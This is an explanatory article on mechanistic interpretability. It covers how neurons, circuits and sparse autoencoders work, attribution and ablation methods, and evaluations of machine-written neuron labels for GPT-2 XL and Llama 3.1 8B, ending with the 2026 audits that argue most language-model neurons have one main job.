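# Explaining model outputs from the inside: what understanding neurons gives practitioners and what it does not

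## What a neuron is and what an explanation has to do

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other AI systems in use today. Nobody writes the rules a network follows. During training, the network runs on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The weights are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can read every weight, but reading billions of numbers does not explain why the network labelled one photograph "ski resort" or got one question wrong.

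Interpretability researchers try to supply such answers. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability look for them in the network's internal parts, of which the neuron is the smallest in common use. People who build, test or are responsible for AI models may need the answers to explain why one output occurred, predict what the model will do when the input changes, repair a fault, or justify a decision to someone else. A true statement about a neuron may not help with any of these tasks.

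### Neurons, circuits and features

A neuron takes in numbers and outputs one number, its activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the arithmetic for InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron multiplies the activations of neurons in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The activation is therefore max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where x₁, x₂, … are the inputs, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, and b is the constant. The network repeats this calculation at every position in the picture, so one neuron can respond to the same pattern wherever it appears.

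One family of early neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. Among other tests of this, Olah and colleagues rotated pictures that activated one of these neurons, and its activation faded as the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of how the neurons work, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

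Neurons in later layers build on those in earlier ones. For example, a car neuron in a middle-to-late layer becomes active when earlier neurons detect windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small set of connected neurons, like these, that together produce one behaviour. The neurons are the circuit's nodes, and the weighted connections between them are its edges.

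Language models contain the same kind of unit within a different architecture. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list in two steps. Attention carries information from one token to another, and then a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. The MLP expands the list into a longer row of neurons, then projects the row back to the original length. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's activation as its value just before that projection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied in the paper, this value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth curve. The product can be negative, and a neuron's positive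 and negative activations may mean different things. The neuron affects the output by adding its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Single neurons are not always the right unit. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a car neuron in one layer but none in the next, where the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and some concepts have no neuron of their own. A concept spread out like this corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

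Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations x and computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned numbers and g is typically the same cut-off at zero as above. The list f is much longer than x (eight times as long in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used), and training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero. A second set of weights then rebuilds x from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of f is a feature, and a circuit can have features as its nodes instead of neurons. The rebuilt x never quite matches the original, and Arora and colleagues count this leftover error, which nobody can interpret, among their reasons for preferring neurons.

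### Reading an activation

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run the model and record the neuron's activation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this for a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 1%, measured how well those regions overlapped with each of 1,825 visual concepts, and named the neuron after the best match. The best match for neuron 150 was "airplane", although the training data had no airplane labels. On a separate set of images, checking whether the neuron's activation passed a fixed threshold distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

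A probe extends the idea to many neurons at once. It is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Neuron labels, probes and thresholds all rest on correlations between activations and inputs. They show that the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it. Bau and colleagues raise this worry about a neuron that activates on trees, since the match might be a spurious correlation with no causal role.

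### Estimating influence

Attribution moves from the input side to the output side. Let e be a neuron's activation and z the output score of interest, for instance the logit of the word the model produced. The gradient ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes when e changes by a tiny amount. The attribution is the activation times the gradient:

attribution = e · ∂z/∂e

If neuron A has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, its attribution is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If neuron B has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2, its attribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Sorting by activation would rank A first, even though B contributes six times as much to this output.

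Ablation checks such an estimate by setting the neuron to zero, running the rest of the model again, and measuring how much z changes. If z is linear in the two neurons, z = 0.01a + 0.2b, then ablating A lowers z by exactly 0.1 and ablating B lowers it by exactly 0.6. Zero can be an unnatural value for a neuron, so many researchers use its average over a set of inputs instead. The test then measures the effect of the neuron's difference from its average. Suppose A is 10 on every input and B averages 1. Replacing A by its average does nothing, and replacing B by its average lowers z by (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A adds 0.1 to every output, so it cannot explain why this output differs from the others. Activation patching instead copies in the value the neuron takes on a different, chosen input.

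Real networks are not linear, so the estimate and the experiment give different results. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would do. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two on connections between model components and found only a weak match (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit). On average, the real effect was about half the estimate. As the paper's title suggests, rough scores may still be good enough for finding circuits, but they are poor evidence of exactly how much any one part contributes.

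The gradient estimate can also miss parts of the model that matter. Attention weights come from softmax, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient there is tiny even where a large change would have an important effect. *AtP* (2024) documents many such misses and reduces them by calculating the actual change in the attention weights and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the underlying score has risen by about log(1/α), which is roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001. It also finds that gradients taken at the midpoint between two states come closer to the true effect than gradients taken at the starting point, which is the usual practice.

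### Ablation, and what it can miss

Bau and colleagues used ablation to test whether the neurons they had named mattered. For the class "ski resort", the four neurons whose removal reduced accuracy most were those for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four of the layer's 512 neurons to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important neurons cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 still left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. This is good causal evidence that the network relies on the snow neuron and the others removed with it to recognise ski resorts as a class, but its output for a single photograph may depend on something else.

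A null result is harder to read. Suppose two neurons, C and D, both have an activation of 5, and compare three ways in which an output might depend on them:

| Neurons left on | Output = sum of C and D | Output = larger of C and D | Output = smaller of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When C and D are both 5 and the output is the larger of the two, ablating either one alone changes nothing, although together they determine the output completely. Gradients don't solve this problem. At a tie, the gradient has no single value. If C rises to 5.1, gradient-based attribution gives C a score of 5.1 and D a score of 0, yet ablating C lowers the output by only 0.1. Averaging the gradient as C goes from 5.1 down to 0 (Integrated Gradients) reduces C's score to 0.1, but this matches the result of ablating C alone,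 so it also fails to show the pair's joint effect.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the difficulty to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller also describes a variant in which one part produces the effect and a second part takes over only after the first is removed. Researchers had already seen such backups in language models. Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where the effects of several parts acting on the same output usually add up, so removing the parts one at a time reveals each one's effect.

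Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat the three columns of the table as three kinds of logic gate, ADDER, OR and AND, and find that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. To find all three, they test in both directions. Starting with everything on and removing one part at a time reveals ADDER and AND gates, while starting with everything off and restoring one part at a time reveals ADDER and OR gates. In the table, switching on C alone raises the "larger" output from 0 to 5. A search that only prunes parts one by one will discard C as useless and then keep D as indispensable. The resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly, but if an engineer relies on it and disables D, the behaviour will continue through C.

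Researchers can also increase a neuron's activation. Steering means raising or lowering chosen internal values while the model runs to change its output. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues activated 20 neurons associated with doors, and doors appeared in the walls. Activating the same neurons in the sky or on a tree produced no door. A neuron's effect on the output depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which is one reason to doubt that a one-word label can predict that effect.

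### What an explanation is for

People explain things to one another for different purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several from research on human explanation, including anticipating future decisions, correcting a mistaken line of reasoning, blaming a particular component, and justifying or persuading. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, sort the needs by audience instead. Developers want to remove a behaviour, deployment engineers want to debug failures, clinicians want to validate the reasoning, end users want to decide whether to override an output, and auditors want to enforce rules.

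Each of the four jobs named at the start has its own test. An account of why one output occurred concerns a single input and can be checked by an intervention on that input. A prediction concerns inputs nobody has tried, so the natural test is to give people the explanation and a new input and ask them to forecast the output. A repair succeeds if it removes the fault and keeps the model's other abilities intact. Orgad and colleagues add that it should beat ordinary remedies such as rewording the prompt or further training. A justification has to be something its recipient can understand and rely on.

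An explanation that serves one purpose well can fail at another. Suppose a scene classifier like Bau and colleagues' labels a photograph of a snow-covered car park "ski resort". An engineer sets the snow neuron to zero, runs the photograph again, and the label changes to "parking lot". This explains the original label reasonably well. But leaving the neuron at zero permanently would be a bad repair, because the network needs it to recognise real ski resorts. The engineer also cannot predict from this result how the network will label a snowy street, where the house neuron is active too. A customer who complains about the label has no use for the neuron's number, but might accept "there was snow in the picture". Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and cannot learn this from a list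 of active pixels.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

"There was snow in the picture" sounds right, and in the example it is also true of the network, but an explanation can sound right without being true of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works. The judge would probably be better off with no explanation.

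Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that explains each answer by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on. Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot measure its faithfulness, because they would already need to know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simple enough to read will be faithful on every input, and they argue for asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

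A counterfactual test checks an explanation's faithfulness by changing one thing in the input and running the model again. For example, a language model should continue "The parents" with "are". If the plural noun drives that choice, the model should continue "The parent" with "is". Anyone who can query a model can run this test without access to its internals, so it is a natural baseline for explanations built from neurons. However, it has the same weakness as ablation. If two words in a prompt would each be enough to produce the answer, changing either one alone won't change the answer, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

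## Machine-written labels for neurons, and how they held up when tested

Bau and colleagues named neurons by comparing them with a fixed list of visual concepts. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and nobody has a list of everything they might respond to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

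### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels

The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 replied with a short label, such as "days of the week".

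To score the label, they gave it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with excerpts that had no activations marked. The simulator predicted the activation at each token from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict it. Each score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

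Most labels scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, as quoted in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the method worked worse on larger models and that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neuron's activations on them.

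OpenAI also pointed out that the labels describe only what makes a neuron active. A neuron that activates on full stops might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help the model count sentences. "Full stops" would be a correct label in both cases.

### Checking the best labels on new text

A few months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and on no other text. Such a claim can fail in two ways, so they measured two rates:

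- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron is active.
- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label.

To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each one. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

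The best-scoring labels in the experiment had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. This means the neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the text that fitted its label, and half of the text that activated it did not fit. The labels did carry information about their neurons, since their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the same labels were paired with randomly chosen neurons.

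Some errors followed a pattern. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it tended to be inactive on weekdays that did not follow "on", so it may have responded to a kind of phrase more than to weekdays. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was just as active on words such as "major" and "drastic". In most errors, though, the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to the label.

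Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a weak response counted as much as a strong one. A higher threshold might change the recall, but it would not make the "minor changes" label accurate, because that neuron activated as strongly on "major" as on "minor".

The labels' vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether a question mark should activate a neuron labeled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Two people could therefore measure different precision for the same label without either making a mistake.

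### Why top-activating examples flatter a label

How could a label score above 0.8 and still be wrong so often? A small count with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 excerpts mention a weekday, and that a neuron labelled "days of the week" behaves like this:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday in the excerpt | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| No weekday | 64 | 9,836 | 9,900 |
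| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Precision is 64/100 = 0.64 and recall is 64/128 = 0.50, the same as Huang and colleagues' averages. If the 20 excerpts with the highest activations all mention a weekday, anyone who looks only at those 20 will find the label perfect. They will have measured recall only on the neuron's strongest activations, leaving out the 108 weaker ones and the 36 weekday mentions that did not activate the neuron.

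Adding five random excerpts, as Bills and colleagues did, does little to reveal the label's errors. The label is wrong on 36 + 64 = 100 of the 10,000 excerpts, or 1%, so the chance that five random excerpts include none of these errors is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. On the random excerpts, the simulator will usually predict low activations and the neuron will usually be inactive, and the match will count in the label's favor.

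The remedy is to sample where errors would occur. Writing sentences about weekdays reveals the 36 misses, and sampling from all 128 activating excerpts reveals the 64 that don't mention a weekday. Huang and colleagues did both. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between GPT-4's score and F1 across the 300 labels. All 300 had scored at least 0.8, so the score may still be informative over its full range, but it didn't help identify which of the best labels to trust.

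### Whether the labelled neurons carry the concept

In their second test, Huang and colleagues used a form of activation patching to check whether the model uses the labelled neurons as their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose the researchers run the 2023 prompt but give a neuron the value it had on the 2000 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron did not carry the year for this task.

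A single neuron rarely has so much influence, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons whose labels named the same concept. They built tasks around common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and used only prompts that the model completed correctly. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's labels for the concept had scored. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the output changed as predicted. For comparison, they swapped neurons chosen at random and neurons whose activations on the test inputs closely followed the concept.

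Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Those labelled as number neurons did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by measured activation. Choosing by activation worked well in the first layer, where the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer did carry the concepts, but the labels were a poor way to find the neurons responsible. Huang and colleagues concluded that an engineer who used the labels to decide which weights to edit would do about as well picking neurons at random.

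This is weaker evidence against any particular label. A neuron can respond to years without helping the model add one to them, and other neurons can compensate for a change, as the backups described earlier do. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the output as predicted, but they acknowledge that a label might pass on a task nobody has tried.

### Transluce's labels for Llama 3.1 8B

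In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each neuron got one label for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. For example, the excerpts that activated one neuron most positively mentioned the east coast and the eastern Sierra, while those that activated it most negatively were about the Pacific Northwest.

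The method follows Bills and colleagues, with two main changes. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidate labels for each pole. A small simulator, also trained for this task, scored the candidates, and the best one went into the database. Choosing among many candidates matters because their scores vary widely. In one example with five candidates, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model.

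Choi and colleagues also had a member of their team write labels for 100 neurons. This person could test labels on the simulator and revise them. The machine-written labels scored 0.61 on average and the person's 0.55, and the machine-written label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator had been trained on machine-written labels, which might have raised their scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The machine-written labels still scored higher, at 0.38 to the person's 0.34.

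The score dropped from 0.61 to 0.38 when only the simulator changed and the labels and neurons stayed the same. A score therefore depends on both the label and the simulator, so the difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 average for GPT-2 XL does not show that labels had become four times as good. Choi and colleagues also warn that their simulator may have learned links between labels and activations that make no sense to a person, in which case a label could score high without helping a human reader.

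Their scoring also has the weakness from the weekday example, perhaps more severely, because it used 20 top-activating excerpts and only five random ones. The researchers say that the labels do not cover a neuron's full range of behaviour. They noticed that neurons with high attribution for an output often had activations below the range that the labels describe, which is a problem for anyone using the labels to explain that output. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on non-biblical text.

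*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several labels. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups of meanings per neuron in the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that it studied. Repeatedly revising the labels raised the average score in those layers from between 0.33 and 0.46 to between 0.39 and 0.52. The method still starts from text that activates the neuron strongly, so it is likely to miss meanings that occur only at lower activations.

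### Human raters and ordinary inputs

People can judge labels in place of a simulator, but researchers usually show them only the inputs that activate a neuron most. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well a neuron's activation correlates with human judgements of whether a label fits each image, across a whole image collection. Asking three people about every image would have cost around $600 for one neuron and one label.

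To reduce the cost, they used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, to guess which images fitted the label. They then picked mostly images where the guess and the neuron's activation suggested a large contribution to the correlation. To keep this selection from skewing the estimate, they gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be picked. The method needed about one-thirtieth as many ratings as random picking.

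Rater error was harder to deal with. Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images. With one rater per image, the workers would correctly mark about 44 of the 50, but they would also wrongly mark about 6,500 of the others, far outnumbering the real examples. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings of each image, starting from either the assumption that any given concept is rare or SigLIP's guess.

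The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) covers five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, a vision transformer and ResNet-50. For each neuron and label, three raters judged 180 images, which cost about $2.20. The correlations, averaged over both networks and all ways of combining the ratings, ranged from 0.09 for the worst method to 0.15 for the best. A few neurons in the vision transformer had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to activate only on ibex and mountain goats. No ResNet-50 neuron had a label that came close to 0.5.

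These correlations are low partly because a concept that is either present or absent cannot fully match a neuron that is active to many different degrees, even if the label is the best one available. The raters also agreed with each other only weakly, and the researchers expected errors of 20% to 25% in their estimates. The best method's average on the vision transformer also depended on the starting assumption. It was 0.10 when the calculation assumed that concepts are rare and 0.25 when it used SigLIP's guesses. The second figure may be too high, since this method had also used SigLIP to choose its labels.

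The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the correlations themselves, and it also held in a practical task. The researchers used labels alone to pick ResNet-50 neurons that might recognise classes from other image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of ten everyday classes, neurons picked using the best method's labels had an average AUROC of 0.787 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect, which has a language model describe the images that activate a neuron most.

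### What the statistical guarantees assume

A label also depends on which images or texts the researcher used. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives two mathematical results about this for methods that choose a label from a list of candidates by measuring how similar each candidate is to the neuron on a set of test images.

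The first result limits how far the measured similarity can be from the true one. Take accuracy as the measure, meaning the share of images on which the neuron is active and the concept present, or neither. With |C| candidates and n images, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the error for every candidate is at most

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so the true accuracy of the chosen label is within 2r, or about 0.046, of the best on the list. This holds only if the list is finite and the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. If a hospital tests a neuron on another hospital's scans, the bound does not apply to its own patients.

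A label can be poor even when its error bound is small. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images, a concept appears in 0.1%, and the two coincide in 0.09%. Accuracy is 95%, but the label fits only 0.09/5 = 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron. (Huang and colleagues would call this a recall of 0.018; Yan and colleagues swap the names of precision and recall.) A label that fitted no images would also be 95% accurate. Such a label would not score well on AUROC, but for rare concepts AUROC's error bound is far wider. With the same list and number of images, and a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.

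The second result is about stability. Yan and colleagues draw a new set of images from the original set, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method again. After 100 rounds of this, called bootstrapping, they collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the rounds. The outcome is a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. They tried this with Network Dissection, which names neurons by overlap as Bau and colleagues did, and with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and captions. The table gives averages over neurons, with set sizes for 90 of the 100 rounds:

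| Network | Network Dissection: share of rounds won by top label | Network Dissection: labels in set | CLIP-Dissect: share of rounds won by top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection's most frequent label came up in barely a quarter of the rounds, so a researcher who ran the method once would often have reported a different label.

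Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is on the candidate list and that its true similarity to the neuron is higher than every other candidate's by at least some margin Δ. With accuracy as the measure, and again 1,000 candidates and 10,000 images, the chance of a wrong label in one round is below 1% by their formula if Δ is 0.05, but the formula gives no useful limit if Δ is 0.03. Nobody knows Δ for a real neuron, and it will be tiny when the list contains near-synonyms. The calculation also treats the rounds as independent, although they all reuse the same original images.

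A label can therefore be stable and wrong. Yan and colleagues mention a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to a hospital's markings on the scan. If the markings and the opacity nearly always appear together in the test images, "lung opacity" may be chosen in every round. Scans with only one of the two would reveal the mistake.

### Using a label on one's own input

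Suppose a company uses a language model to pull dates out of messages, and the model returns a date for "The sale is live on Facebook". An engineer finds an active neuron labelled "days of the week". Huang and colleagues found that a neuron with that label was also regularly active on "Facebook" after "on". The activity here might therefore only reflect the wording of the phrase, so it isn't enough to show that the model mistook Facebook for a weekday.

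The engineer can treat the label as a guess about what the neuron responds to, and should first compare the neuron's activation on this input with its activations in the excerpts the label was based on. If the activation is much lower on this input, the label may not apply to it. If it is similar, the engineer can test the guess with a few edited messages, such as "The sale is live through Facebook", "The sale is live on Friday" and "Friday is the day of the sale". A neuron that is active for the second and third messages but not the first fits its label better than one that is active only after "on".

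None of this shows that the neuron contributed to the wrong date. To find out, the engineer has to ablate the neuron on the original message and see whether the wrong date disappears.

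## Does each neuron have one meaning? The 2026 audits of language models

A neuron label can fail because it is poorly worded or because the neuron has no single meaning to describe. For years, most interpretability researchers thought the neurons were the problem, and many switched to sparse autoencoders to find units that were easier to interpret. In October and November 2026, three studies reported that most neurons in language models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. The studies measured different things, which matters when applying their results.

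### Why neurons looked tangled

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to have the same problem. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of 2023 research, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

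The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose each of five concepts produces its own pair of activations, evenly spaced around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
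| boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| music | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. When only a dog is present, the test for "dog" gives 1, the tests for "apple" and "music" give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. If the network ignores everything below 0.5, only "dog" remains, and the same works for the other four concepts. But neither neuron identifies a concept on its own. A positive activation of neuron A could come from a dog, an apple or music.

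The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. A dog and a heart together produce activations of 0.19 and 0.59. The tests for "dog" and "heart" give only 0.19 each, while the test for "apple" gives 0.62, so the network wrongly detects an apple. (The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of error.) Such errors are rare if the concepts are rare. If each one appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about one input in 1,000 contains two or more of the five.

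On this view, any two concepts that seldom occur together can share a neuron, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings doesn't help a researcher find the others. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to separate these meanings, but by 2024 and 2025 they had disappointed many of their users. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

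### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and OpenAI's study of neuron labels, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the canonical examples and that researchers can study neurons directly.

The essay's main figures for language models come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits count neuron poles, meaning each neuron's positive and negative activations taken separately. They separate the two because the activation is a product, u × SiLU(g), where u and g are the two weighted sums mentioned earlier and SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is the smooth curve. SiLU is close to g when g is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28. If g is 4, the neuron's "gate" is open, and the activation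 is about 11.8 when u is 3 and −11.8 when u is −3. If g is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is only about −0.2 when u is 3. Strong activations of either sign therefore usually need an open gate, and u decides the sign. The neuron adds its fixed list of numbers to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so the two poles can have quite different effects.

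Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages are for poles, not neurons. If the results for a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and most of those neurons would still have two meanings, one for each sign.

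The essay acknowledges that "one main job" is a loose standard. One neuron responds strongly to text about Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people related to Trump. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether a neuron meets the standard depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it, whether that cut-off is a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation, and whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

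The number of functions a neuron appears to have also depends on the tool used to study it. An automated tool found apparently unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was active just before the word "boat". The tool missed the connection because it analyzed only the text before each activation.

### A new reading of the old evidence

If neurons don't mix concepts arbitrarily, the famous examples need another explanation. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it is also active on pool tables and fox faces, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. These results suggest that "V shape" is more than a clever name for two kinds of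 picture, because it also fits pictures that are neither cats nor cars and rules out some animals. The neuron still detects cats and cars, though, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make that clear.

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit as evidence of superposition. In that circuit, a car neuron seemed to pass its information to neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car information from that combination, so the dog neurons aren't storing it in superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this type.

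The last layer of InceptionV1 provides a more direct test. Almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret in the original network. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This pattern fits ordinary generalisation better than superposition, which predicts that a small network will combine unrelated concepts. These results cover only one family of image classifiers, and what counts as "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement.

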